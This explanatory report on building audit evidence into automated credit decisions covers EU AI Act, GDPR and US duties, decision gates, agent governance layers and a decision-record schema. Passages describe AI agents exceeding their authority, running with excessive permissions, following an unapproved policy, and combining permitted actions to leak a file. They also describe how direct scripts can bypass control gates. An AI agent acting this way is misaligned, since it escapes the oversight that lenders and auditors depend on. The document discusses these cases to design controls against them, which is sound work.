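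- **Documentation.** On a reasoned request, a provider must hand over everything needed to show that the system conforms, in an official EU language that the authority can easily understand, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*.
- **Logs.** The same article gives authorities access to automatically generated logs that the provider controls.
- **Development data.** Article 74 grants full access to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system, so far as the authority's task requires it. Access can be remote, for example through a programming interface.
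- **Source code.** The authority must show that it needs the code to assess conformity, and that tests and checks based on the other material have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

Putting source code last fits Hauer and colleagues' point that code alone shows little about how a model behaves. Designers can also use this order to decide where to spend money. A read-only account with a plain description of each field will probably be used more than a secure room for reading code. The provider must also keep the data sets as they were during training, because a database that staff have since updated cannot show what the model learned from.

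The payments into the refused applicant's bank account are not development data and may not appear in an automatic log. To get them, an authority would have to use its general powers and the deployer's duty to cooperate, neither of which sets a format. If the lender designed access only around the list above, it could satisfy every item and still leave out the evidence that proves the applicant right.

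The amended Article 77 also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, request documentation through the market surveillance authority. The market surveillance authority must supply it electronically and in machine-readable form, so scanned pages would not be enough.

The European Parliament and Council also partly resolved the conflict over ethnicity data. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when no other data would do. They must restrict access to the data, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and not pass it to other parties. The lender could therefore run the comparison itself and give its supervisor the results. It is less clear whether the supervisor could examine the underlying data.

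### Reasons owed to the person affected

The duties described so far are owed mainly to authorities. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the affected person the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on a system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights.

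The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Neither "insufficient creditworthiness" nor "your income was too low" meets that standard. If the explanation gave the income figure of €1,100, the applicant could see that one of her wages was missing. The Act does not specify whether the "main elements" include such figures.

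According to an opinion piece published by the research programme AlgoSoc, the right in Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect because the GDPR's equivalent overshadows it. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. artificialintelligenceact.eu lists it as applying from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the rules defining that category do not start until December 2027. Designers would do better to build for the GDPR, which the 2026 regulation expressly leaves unaffected.

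Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even when a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, so designers should check whether it has changed.

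This right fills part of the gap that Article 14 of the AI Act leaves, because the refused applicant can insist that a person look at her case. But the lender must staff the reviews. The rules settle 9,500 people's applications each day. If one in a hundred of those people asked for a review, the lender would have 95 more files a day and, at 30 minutes each, would need six more reviewers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to credit agencies in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the German agency SCHUFA about her score, and the agency withheld details of its calculation as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, since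 the bank usually cannot explain the score and the agency would not have to. An agency therefore needs to know how its customers use its scores, and calling the scores recommendations does not protect it. The court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". To show that its reviewers really decide, a lender should record what else they looked at and how often they departed from the score.

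The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), came in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that her GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" means the company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor an exhaustive account of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

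An engineer can build that last option by having the system rerun the refused application with an income of €1,900 and report whether the outcome changes. This works only if the lender has kept the model and rules it used on the day of the refusal.

The court also held that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. The lender should therefore store the explanation for the customer separately from the confidential details, and be able to send both to an authority under the same decision number.

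### The United States

American law has required reasons for credit refusals since long before machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score, and "insufficient creditworthiness" is hardly more specific. The reasons must also reflect the factors the lender actually used, so the software has to derive them from the calculation or rule that decided the case. Having a clerk pick a plausible reason from a list afterwards does not meet the standard. Lenders must keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, more than four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

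Banks also follow supervisory guidance on models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which had set expectations for testing and controlling models since 2011. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a language-model agent that a bank adds to read applicants' bank statements. Regulation B still applies if the bank then refuses the application.

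FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, warns in its 2026 regulatory oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that the many steps they take can make an outcome hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider tracking what agents do and deciding where a person must approve an action. The report creates no new duties, but firms can use it to anticipate what examiners may ask.

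California defines human involvement more exactly than any of the European texts. Its privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant matters such as lending, housing, employment and health care. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A business could document this with records of the reviewer's training, the material the reviewer opened, and the reviewer's permissions. From 1 January 2027, businesses must notify people before using the technology and give them a right to information and, in many cases, a right to opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. California's privacy law exempts data that federal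 financial privacy law already covers, so these rules probably matter more to employers and landlords than to banks.

Colorado's law has been less stable. In 2024 the state passed a broad act on high-risk AI, due to take effect in February 2026, and in August 2025 it postponed the start to 30 June 2026. The legislature has continued to reconsider the act, so a company with customers there should check the current text before building to the 2024 version.

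### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to a designer's checklist, though it binds only federal government bodies and would not apply to a private lender. Before putting a system into production, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

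The questionnaire asks, among other things, whether an audit trail records the system's decisions and identifies the authorised decision-maker, whether people can override the system, and whether the department will log each override. Designers see these questions while they can still change the system, and good answers can reduce its impact score. A department can answer "yes" and then build a poor log, but the questions would still have been useful in Michigan, where nobody could tell from the records whether an employee had considered a case.

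### The duties in one table

Each date below is when the duty starts to apply. The AI Act dates are for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring, that are not exempt under the rule on older systems.

| Duty | Design consequence | Applies from | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Art. 12: provider enables automatic logs | Log versions, failures, outputs and alerts in an extensible format | 2 December 2027 | The fields, except for remote biometric identification |
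| AI Act, Arts. 19 and 26: provider and deployer keep logs for at least six months | Set a period for each record type; add a legal hold | 2 December 2027 | How much longer a system's purpose requires |
| AI Act, Art. 14: provider enables override and stop | Make reversals reach every copy of a decision; build and test a stop | 2 December 2027 | "Safe state"; any measure of automation bias |
| AI Act, Art. 26: deployer assigns overseers and suspends risky use | Record names, authority and triggers; keep someone on call | 2 December 2027 | How much competence and authority is enough |
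| AI Act, Art. 20: provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls | Track who runs which version; allow a return to an earlier one | 2 December 2027 | How fast "immediately" is |
| AI Act, Art. 21: provider gives documents and logs to authorities | Prepare exports with plain field descriptions | 2 December 2027 | File format and response time |
| AI Act, Art. 74: provider opens documents, development data and sometimes code | Preserve training data; offer read-only remote access | 2 August 2026 | Access to the evidence behind a single decision |
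| AI Act, Art. 79: company corrects a risky system on order | Keep a tested fallback that staff can start within 15 working days | 2 August 2026 | What correction is adequate |
| AI Act, Art. 86: deployer explains a decision | Show the system's role and the figures it used | 2 August 2026, though the high-risk category starts later | "Main elements" |
| GDPR, Art. 22: company offers human intervention and a way to contest | Route challenges to someone who can change the outcome | 25 May 2018 | How strongly a decision must draw on a score |
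| GDPR, right of access: company explains the logic | Test how different data would change the result; separate out trade secrets | 25 May 2018 | How much detail each person needs |
| Regulation B: US lender gives specific reasons | Derive reasons from the factors actually used; keep records for 25 months | In force | How to rank reasons from a complex model |
| California rules: business gives notice, information and an opt-out or appeal | Record reviewers' training, the material they opened and their authority | 1 January 2027 | How thorough a reviewer's analysis must be |
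| Canada's directive: federal body assesses impact before launch | Log decisions, decision-makers and overrides | In force | How detailed the audit trail must be |

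## Choosing between compliance added later and compliance designed in

The lender could meet most of these duties with either of two designs. In the first, engineers add compliance after finishing the credit system. Every night a program copies each component's logs into an archive, a report generator turns the archive into documents for auditors, and a compliance officer signs off the monthly report. In the second, the decision chain produces the evidence as it runs. The software gives each application a case number when the form arrives, and every later step attaches that number to its records. Just before the notice goes out, the software checks that all the required records exist. If any are missing, the decision does not take effect and the application goes to a person.

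On an ordinary day, most applicants would get the same answer from both designs at about the same time. The differences lie elsewhere:

| | Added later | Designed in |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Each component uses its own, and analysts match them afterwards | Every step uses the same number |
| Control point | A person signs a report on decisions that have already taken effect | Software checks each decision before it takes effect |
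| Policies | A shared folder holds the current rules | Each record names the approved version that applied |
| A record is missing | Decisions continue, and someone may notice at the next audit | The decision waits or goes to a reviewer |
| Staff | Analysts assemble evidence when somebody asks for it | Engineers maintain the checks, and reviewers take the cases that fail |

In the first design, the refused applicant's bank payments might sit in one archive and her risk score in another, with nothing to connect them.

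### An identity check with unusable logs

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a real system that started close to compliance added later and moved towards compliance designed in. The system checks the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product, a duty known as Know Your Customer. The older process combined automated rules with human reviewers, handled about 100 cases a day and took a median of two to three days per case. Reviewers worked in several systems and wrote free-form notes, so the company could reconstruct the reasons for some outcomes but not for others.

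The new system used AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and calls other software (tools) to carry them out. One agent coordinated four others, which verified the identity document, fetched credit-bureau data, checked which bank-payment policy applied and determined whether the applicant needed extra verification. The coordinating agent then recommended that the company pass, refer or reject the applicant, and gave its reasons.

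The tools wrote logs from the start, which engineers could use to find faults, but the entries lacked the case number used in the company's main records. An auditor who began with a rejected applicant could not reliably trace which documents the agents had retrieved for that person or which policies they had checked. The company then required the case number on every tool call. The existing tools had no field for it, so engineers had to change the interface of each one, then test and validate it again. After that, internal auditors could reconstruct all the tool calls in a case from its number alone. Guda and colleagues call the interface change substantial, but they do not report how much money or time it took.

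Internal auditors also found that the agents were applying an old policy. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, and an automatic feed had delivered the new policy. Nobody had yet approved it for use, so the agents kept putting those applicants through the extra check. The system's own monitoring did not detect this.

Guda and colleagues give two accounts of when the approval step was introduced. In one, it already existed, and the wait for approval caused the fault. In the other, the company added it afterwards as the remedy. The order matters because in the first account a deliberately designed control caused the failure. Their proposed fix works in either case. While a new version is waiting for approval, the software treats the old one as doubtful and sends the affected cases to a reviewer.

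With the agents in place, about four in five cases finished on the same day, and people completed the rest within a week. This is weak evidence for designing compliance in, because the system's builders reported the result themselves, they had no control group, and the underlying records are confidential. Most of the speed probably came from automating manual work, and agents that kept poor records might have been just as fast. The gain may also be smaller than it looks, since the average is 2.2 days if same-day cases count as one day and reviewed cases took the full week.

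These figures also leave out roughly one applicant in nine, who had only one working contact channel when the system required both a mobile number and an email address. If these applicants are included, about seven in ten applicants got a same-day result. The excluded applicants never became cases, so an audit that starts from case numbers would miss them. The lender could avoid this gap by issuing a case number when someone opens the form.

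### Five rules and a gate

Guda and colleagues distilled the company's obligations into five rules for every case:

1. Every step carries the same case number.
2. An agent can use only the tools that its task requires.
3. Every step that depends on a policy uses the version that is approved and in force.
4. The language model receives only selected fields without personal data, and never a raw document.
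5. Anyone who has the case number can reconstruct the whole basis of the decision, in a form that the company could disclose to the customer.

The second rule addresses another audit finding, that the agents had run under accounts with far wider permissions than their tasks required. No one had misused these permissions, but the company could not justify them to its auditors.

In the design Guda and colleagues propose, software enforces the rules by checking the agent's permission, the kind of data involved and the policy version before each tool call. It also writes a log entry before the call and another after it, so a crash in between leaves a visible unmatched entry.

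The second point is a gate at the end of the case. The gate fetches everything recorded under the case number and first checks the entry numbers for gaps, which would mean an entry was lost. It then looks for a policy, a decision, at least one tool call and, for each use of the language model, proof that the software had removed personal data. Finally, it checks the entries against the rules again. If everything passes, the software saves the outcome; otherwise, the case goes to human review.

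Because the gate runs last, it can hold back a rejection but cannot undo a credit-bureau enquiry that an agent has already made. Guda and colleagues tested the gate in separate software on synthetic applicants, and do not report how often such a gate stopped a real case.

The gate would not have helped the lender's refused applicant. Her income figure was wrong, but her file would have counted as complete because the software had recorded every step and applied the current rules. To catch her case, the lender would have to add its own test, such as checking that the income software has classified every regular payment into the account. Her file would then have gone to a reviewer because the software had not classified her second wage.

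### What the proof covers

Guda and colleagues also prove that the gate passes a case if and only if the case satisfies all five rules. A case that satisfies the rules can't fail any of the gate's tests, so it passes, while a case that breaks a rule fails the test for that rule and goes to review. Much of this follows from the definitions, since the gate tests for the same rules that define a compliant case, so the list of assumptions is more useful to a designer than the proof.

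The most important assumption is that nothing bypasses the controls. If a script calls a tool directly, the call leaves no entry, and the gate can pass a case that broke the rules. Guda and colleagues consider this the main way the guarantee would fail in practice. An engineer at the lender who edits the database to free a stuck application would have the same effect. The lender therefore has to block such routes technically, because telling staff not to use them would not be enough.

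The other assumptions are also demanding. The entries must contain every field that the tests use, and nobody must be able to alter or delete them unnoticed. The lists of permissions and approved policies must be correct, because the gate will accept an outdated policy if someone labels it as current. The software that detects personal data must work correctly and run where the company may lawfully process that data.

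Even if every assumption holds, the proof covers only five rules that three practitioners wrote, and the law contains many others. A fully documented decision can still rest on inaccurate data or discriminate unlawfully. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) explicitly states the same limit for its own evidence gate, which applies the policies an organisation has chosen to encode and does not determine whether the organisation complies with the law. A lender that shows its regulator a certificate of "100% compliant cases" from such a gate should state which rules the certificate covers.

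### Logs for engineers and evidence for auditors

The identity-check logs failed in audit because their designers had engineers in mind. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) bases its design on the difference between logs and audit evidence. A developer writes a log entry to help with debugging, in whatever form seems convenient, and may forget to write one at all. Audit evidence has to be usable by someone who reads it much later, does not know the system and may see only some of the records.

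Tallam therefore sets four requirements for audit evidence. Every record must have the same structure. The system must produce a record for every decision, even if a developer forgets to request one. Anyone must be able to detect later changes to a record. Finally, the records must remain useful when some are missing. Each one identifies its neighbours, so an auditor can tell a lost record from a step that never happened.

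The architecture has five layers, which Tallam calls planes. The reasoning plane decides whether an agent may take a step, considering who delegated the task, what the agent plans to do and what it has already done. The other four carry out that decision with equipment that most large companies already own. Suppose an agent at the lender wants to read the applicant's bank payments, and the reasoning plane allows it for her account only:

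- The network plane lets the agent connect to the bank's service and nothing else.
- The identity plane issues a credential that soon expires.
- The endpoint plane checks that the machine running the agent is in a safe condition.
- The data plane limits the search to her account.

Each plane reports whether it completed its part, and the system combines the reports into one record. By default, the agent cannot proceed if any plane needed for the step fails. Making the decision in one place also helps to catch harmful combinations of permitted actions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and send email, and separate controls could approve both steps without anyone noticing that it had sent the file to an outsider.

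Tallam tested only the core of the design. In 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, the software always calculated the agent's authority correctly, and decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average. The agent and the four enforcing planes were simulated, so these tests do not show that the design works in a company or that auditors find its records useful. The design also depends on agent software that lets the reasoning plane intervene. All agent software allows this when the agent calls a tool, but little of it does when the agent forms its plan.

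Tallam proposes that companies with a system already in use add the control in stages. They first place it at the tool call, where they can always intercept the agent, then extend it to earlier steps as their software permits. From the first stage, the system produces full evidence for the steps the control covers. The lender could similarly hold back each notice until the records behind it exist, and leave the rest of the system as it is for now.

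### Measured costs

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured how saving a record before each answer affects the speed of a system that decides whether an AI agent may make a tool call. If the system cannot save the record, it gives no decision. At low load, saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision (12.9 of 28.6 milliseconds). One customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second with 99% of the answers arriving within half a second, although this rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions.

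That is about five million decisions a day, and the lender makes 10,000. Even if the lender recorded a dozen steps for each application, it would need to save only 1.4 records a second on average. A distant database would be a bigger problem. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction between the system and its database, the system made only about one decision a second.

In exchange, the system had a record of every decision it returned in a series of 70 test runs with 155,946 requests, during which Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of it. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed each record before saving it to disk. In five runs with a database crash, the records of seven decisions that clients had already received were lost. Shaw did not test a system that answers first and writes its log later, which would be closer to the lender's first design.

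The drawback is that the system cannot make decisions while its database is down. In the runs where Shaw shut the database down for 20 of 75 seconds, the system refused a quarter of all requests. Faults also left 287 records of decisions that never reached the client, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A record therefore proves that the system made a decision, but not that anyone acted on it. The lender would need a separate record that the notice went out. Shaw built the system, wrote the tests and ran everything on one laptop, so the results, especially the speeds, may not carry over to a company's servers.

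Older studies measured how much adding such features slows existing databases. In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Impact of GDPR on Database Systems* (2019), logging slowed the widely used database PostgreSQL by 30–40%, and a full set of data protection features halved its speed. *Analyzing the Impact of GDPR on Storage Systems* (2019) reports a much larger loss for Redis, a database built for speed. With complete logs, its capacity fell to about 5% of the original when it saved every entry to disk immediately, and to about 30% when it saved them once a second. Logging would slow both of the lender's designs. But a company that adds it to a finished system may find that its servers are too small, and may be tempted to save entries only once a second, which risks losing the last second of records.

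Guda and colleagues argue that two of their rules, using a shared case number and restricting agents to the tools they need, also improve performance. With a shared case number, the work of reconstructing a case depends on the number of entries in that case, however large the archive grows. The second rule concerns limits set by outside suppliers. If a supplier allows *R* requests a day and each case needs *d* of them, the system can handle at most *R/d* cases a day, and the supplier with the lowest result sets the limit for the whole system. Suppose the credit agency allows the lender 40,000 enquiries a day. That is ample for 10,000 daily applications at one enquiry each, but if a faulty agent made five per application, the lender could process only 8,000. Guda and colleagues say that restricting agents to the tools they need prevents this, but an agent can also call a permitted tool too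 often, so the lender would need to limit the number of calls as well.

None of these measurements shows how much staff time a retrofit takes. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that issues did not consistently or substantially take more effort to resolve in later phases, although engineers commonly assume that late changes take far more effort than early ones. A missing case number may be an exception, since the fix affects every tool at once, but it is not safe to budget on the assumption that retrofits always cost more.

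### Objections to designing it in

Staffing is probably the largest cost at the lender. If a fifth of all applications went to reviewers, as in the identity-check system, the lender would need 125 reviewers instead of about 31. Even a gate that stopped one automatic decision in a hundred would make 95 people a day wait longer for an answer, including some whom the lender would have approved.

Gates tend to be cautious. On 60,000 synthetic cases, the software that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built never allowed an action that it should have stopped or sent to review. They also tested 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, for which two people had independently chosen the same outcome every time. On these cases, software with fixed rules was more conservative than the two people, and a language model came closer to their judgement. A lender could loosen its gate to reduce reviews, but it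 would then accept decisions supported by less evidence.

Another objection is that a system built around today's law may be hard to change. Guda and colleagues describe two recent examples from American credit law. In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on explaining credit refusals made with AI, although lenders still had to give accurate reasons. Amendments to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its results, even without intent. A lender that had written either text into its code would have had to find and change every place it appeared.

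The usual answer is to keep the rules outside the code. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes policy files that software reads as it runs. In its retail banking example, a payment with a risk score of 0.70 or more needs a supervisor's approval, and the bank can change that threshold by issuing a new version of the file. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues add a trial period called shadow mode, in which the system records the decisions a new rule would have produced but doesn't act on them. Before switching a rule on, the lender could see how many more applicants it would send to reviewers. The delay that troubled the identity-check company remains, because someone still has to approve each version.

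Checks built into a design also cannot cover everything. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), which concerns a language for writing legal rules that computers can process, distinguishes checking a design in advance from auditing logs afterwards. Checking in advance can prevent breaches, but some duties depend on what people do while the system runs, and the rules may change, so a company with good built-in checks still needs audits.

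The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) presents a formal model in which standard procedures and detailed logs make a system easier to audit, but also give insiders a more stable boundary to work within. The overall effect can be good or bad, depending on the circumstances. The model is theoretical, but the lender could easily face the same problem. If the gate requires a written reason for each reviewed case, a hurried reviewer can paste in the same sentence every time, and every file will pass. The first design is at least as vulnerable, since its compliance officer signs a monthly summary and may never open a file.

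The better argument for designing a system to keep evidence from the start is that a company cannot create some of that evidence later. The identity-check company could add case numbers to future tool calls, but that did not supply the links missing from earlier ones. If the lender does not keep the applicant's bank payments or the version of the rules it used to refuse her, it will not be able to answer her complaint, however much it later spends on reports.

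### When adding compliance later is reasonable

Adding compliance later is often reasonable when the existing system already keeps the important evidence. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four kinds of system against six groups of information needed to reconstruct a decision. Systems that use only handwritten rules provide five of the six almost automatically, because the same inputs and rules always give the same result. Systems that combine a model with rules, like the lender's, provide some of them, machine-learning models alone provide few, and AI agents provide none in full. This is one researcher's analysis using his own scheme, and he did not measure working systems. Still, it suggests that an agency with a simple benefits calculator can start with a log export, provided it keeps the inputs, every version of the rules, and a record of what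 its staff considered, which Michigan's agency did not keep.

Low stakes are another good reason to leave out a gate. If software sorts the lender's incoming email by department, a mistake wastes a few hours and staff can correct it, so a gate would take more time than it saved. The same may be true of a system that the lender will replace within months, as long as it preserves the records.

An organisation may also need only overall patterns. *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization* (2022) describes a way to infer which log entries belong to the same case when they have no shared identifier, using knowledge of how the process normally runs. This could let the lender avoid changing every tool if its supervisor wants to know how long applications usually take. Because the matches are only probable, they would be a poor basis for telling a court why the lender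 refused a particular applicant.

European lenders have a further reason to hesitate before adding a gate that can stop decisions, because it might count as a significant design change and end the AI Act's exemption for older systems. Adding a nightly log export seems less likely to end the exemption. The exemption could therefore discourage companies from improving the systems that most need improvement.

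From the first day, a new system that makes serious decisions about people should record a case number at every step, the version of each rule and model, and the inputs as they arrived. This matters most when the system involves several suppliers or AI agents. The lender can postpone the report generator, dashboards and export formats, because engineers can build those from stored records whenever an auditor or regulator asks for them.

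## Recording each decision

The records of one decision often end up with several teams, none of which has the whole story. At the lender, four teams would each keep a trace of the refusal:

- The data scientists' model server logs that model 3.4 estimated a 6.8% risk of default.
- The credit team's rule engine, the software that applies the business rules, logs that one rule refused the application.
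- The infrastructure team's monitoring shows that the request took two seconds and caused no errors.
- The compliance team has a folder with the policy that set the limit at 6%.

All four traces are accurate, but none contains the applicant's income. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) calls this the "Fragmented Trace Problem". He found more than 25 published formats for recording automated decisions, but none covered all four kinds of trace. The log of Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule engine, came closest. It records the input, the result and the policy version, but has no place for a model's details, a human override or the other systems that took part.

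A shared case number, like the one the identity-check company added to its tool calls, would connect the lender's four traces, but her income would still be missing because no team recorded it.

### The Decision Event Schema

Solozobov proposes the Decision Event Schema, a template for one record per decision. Software can check each record against the template and reject it if a required field is missing. Ten fields are always required: the template's version, the decision's number and type, the kind of logic, the outcome, whether a person overrode it, the time, a sequence number, a code linking the record to the previous one, and the level of detail. The schema has many more fields, in six groups. Solozobov designed each group to counter one way records lose value over time.

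The first group, decision context, covers what started the decision, the software settings, and every input with its source and version. An entry containing only "income: €1,100" is hard to interpret after the software that produced the figure changes.

Decision logic covers the rules in the order the system tried them, the model's version and output, and how the system combined the rules with that output. When a system uses both a model and rules, as the lender's does, any record above the lowest level of detail must describe at least two kinds of logic and how they fit together. Otherwise, a record could include the 6.8% and the refusal but not the rule that connects them.

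The decision boundary group lists the earlier decisions that fed into the recorded decision and the systems that receive its outcome. It also describes what each pair of systems agreed to exchange. Without this group, the records would cover a shrinking part of the chain as companies keep adding systems.

Decision quality covers the model's confidence, the date of its last calibration, the share of expected inputs that arrived, the age of the oldest input, and any known faults or alerts.

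The strictest rules concern human overrides. Even the shortest record must show whether a person overrode the system. If someone did, the record must also contain the original outcome, the new outcome, the time, the person's role and pseudonym, and the reason. If nobody did, the fields for the two outcomes and the time must be absent, so a half-completed override fails the check. Solozobov's description of the shortest records leaves out the person and the reason, so the lender's own software should reject an override without them.

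When a person makes the original decision, as the lender's reviewers do for middling applications, the record must always identify the reviewer and give the reason, even without an override. If a supervisor later reverses the reviewer's decision, the software writes a second, linked record, because one record has room for only one person. Solozobov also cites a logging design for hospitals that records whether a radiologist accepted or ignored an AI finding, which lets the hospital tell a model's error from a doctor's.

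The last group holds the time, the duration, the level of detail and the retention period. Once the software has sealed a record, nobody may change it. Facts that emerge later, such as whether a customer repaid, go into new records that refer to the original.

Nobody has yet measured how well the schema works in use. Solozobov also derived the requirements against which he compared it with other formats, so his own schema was almost certain to meet them best. He accepts that staff may start filling in the fields by rote. Still, as a checklist, the schema is more specific than anything in the AI Act.

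### The refused applicant's record

Suppose the lender lowered its limit on Monday, 9 March 2026, and refused the applicant the next day. Her record might read as follows, with the field names in plain English. The numbers in the last column refer to the lender's list of ten questions.

| Field group | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Decision C-48213: credit application, started by the online form | Used to find the record |
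| Context | Loan requested: €8,000 (form) | Similar people (7) |
| Context | Income: €1,100 a month (income software 5.2) | Source of income (1), similar people (7) |
| Context | Existing debts: €2,400 (credit agency file, 10 March) | Similar people (7) |
| Context | Settings: configuration 118 | Versions (2) |
| Logic | Model 3.4: 6.8% risk of default | Versions (2), what settled the outcome (4) |
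| Logic | Rule set 41, approval A-207: "refuse above 6%" | Versions (2), who chose the limit (3), what settled the outcome (4) |
| Logic | Method: rules act on the model's estimate. Outcome: refuse | What settled the outcome (4) |
| Boundary | Earlier decision: income record I-90377 | Source of income (1), others affected (8) |
| Boundary | Recipient: notice service, notice N-48213, reason 07 | Real reason (6) |
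| Quality | Inputs present: 100%. Model calibrated: 15 January. Known faults: none. Alerts: none. Risk level: high | Check on income data (9) |
| Override | None | Intervention (5) |
| Time | 10 March 2026, 09:14:09 UTC. Duration: 2.1 seconds. Sequence number: 5,118,204. Detail: full. Retention: credit decisions | What settled the outcome (4) |

A real record would also contain the template's version and the code that ties it to the previous record.

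This record shows that every expected input arrived, no alert went off, and the rules engine applied the current rule correctly. The error appears only in income record I-90377, which lists two monthly payments into her account: €1,100 from a supermarket, which the software counted as wages, and €800 from a cleaning company, which it left unclassified.

A reader can answer questions 1, 2 and 4 from these two records alone, but the rest need other material. A reader can trace the reasons for the 6% limit through approval A-207, and the lender keeps the staff permissions and the notice itself elsewhere. Questions 7 to 9 require a search across many records. For example, an analyst looking for others with the same problem would search the income records for regular payments that the software left unclassified.

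Suppose the applicant complains, and a reviewer approves her loan on 24 March. The software leaves C-48213 unchanged and writes a new record linked to it. The new record gives the original outcome (refuse), the new one (approve), the time, the reviewer's pseudonym, and the reviewer's authority to approve loans up to €10,000. The reason given is "Second wage missed; income is €1,900." The lender now also has part of an answer to question 10, what it did once it knew.

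### Chains of models, agents and suppliers

Each record in the schema can link to the earlier decisions behind it and show how the system used them, for example as an input or a constraint. An auditor can then trace the notice back to the rule, the model and the income software.

The lender should record the data that each component sends and the data that the next one receives. Suppose the income software sends an annual figure of €13,200 and the model reads it as monthly. Each component's log would look normal, so to find the error someone would have to compare what one sent with what the other was designed to receive. The schema has fields for the agreed format and for whether the system carries on, stops, offers a reduced service or tries again when a component fails. If the income software does not respond and the system carries on with an income of zero, the lender will refuse a well-paid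 applicant, and the record should show why.

The list of systems that receive the outcome is optional in the schema because, in some designs, the sender has no record of which systems read its messages. The lender should require this list for refusals so that it knows where to send a reversal.

Suppliers' components are harder to include in the record. Solozobov describes a prototype military battle-management system in which each message lists the data behind it, so an operator can trace a bad recommendation back to the algorithm that caused it. This works only if every algorithm sends its messages through the same channel, because the operator can't trace a recommendation past a component that communicates only through its own interface.

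Suppose a vendor runs the lender's income software. The lender can record what it sent, what it received, when, and which version number the vendor gave. It cannot record why the software left the €800 unclassified, or whether the vendor changed the software without changing the version number. If the vendor collects the payments directly from the applicant's bank, the lender never sees them, so an auditor cannot use the lender's records to trace the €1,100 back to individual payments. The lender should therefore require the vendor to return, with each income figure, the list of payments with their classifications, a version number that changes with every update, and the reference number of the vendor's own record.

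AI agents are also hard to record, because the schema is for separate, identifiable decisions and excludes generative AI with open-ended output. If a language-model agent read the bank statements, the lender could still record the agent's final income figure as a decision, but would need another format for the instructions, documents and intermediate text that led to it.

### How much detail to keep

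A system that makes thousands of decisions a second may not be able to keep a long record of each, so Solozobov proposes three evidence tiers, each with a set level of detail. The record sizes he gives for the tiers are estimates.

| Tier | Size per record | Contents | Decisions it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 200–500 bytes | The ten compulsory fields | All |
| Sampled | 2–5 KB | Also the inputs, a shortened account of the logic, and the risk level | Those that cross a set threshold, such as high risk or low confidence |
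| Full | 5–20 KB | All six groups | High-stakes or unusual ones |

The sampled tier does not involve random sampling, despite its name. For high-risk AI systems, Solozobov recommends at least this tier for every decision, and the full tier for any decision with an alert or an override. Lightweight records alone would therefore not be enough for the lender's credit model.

The lender has little reason to keep records small anyway. At 10 KB each, 10,000 decisions a day take up 100 MB, or about 18 GB over six months, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Lightweight records of 500 bytes would take up about 0.9 GB, saving at most about 17 GB. Scanned documents would add far more, with one 1 MB scan per application taking up 10 GB a day.

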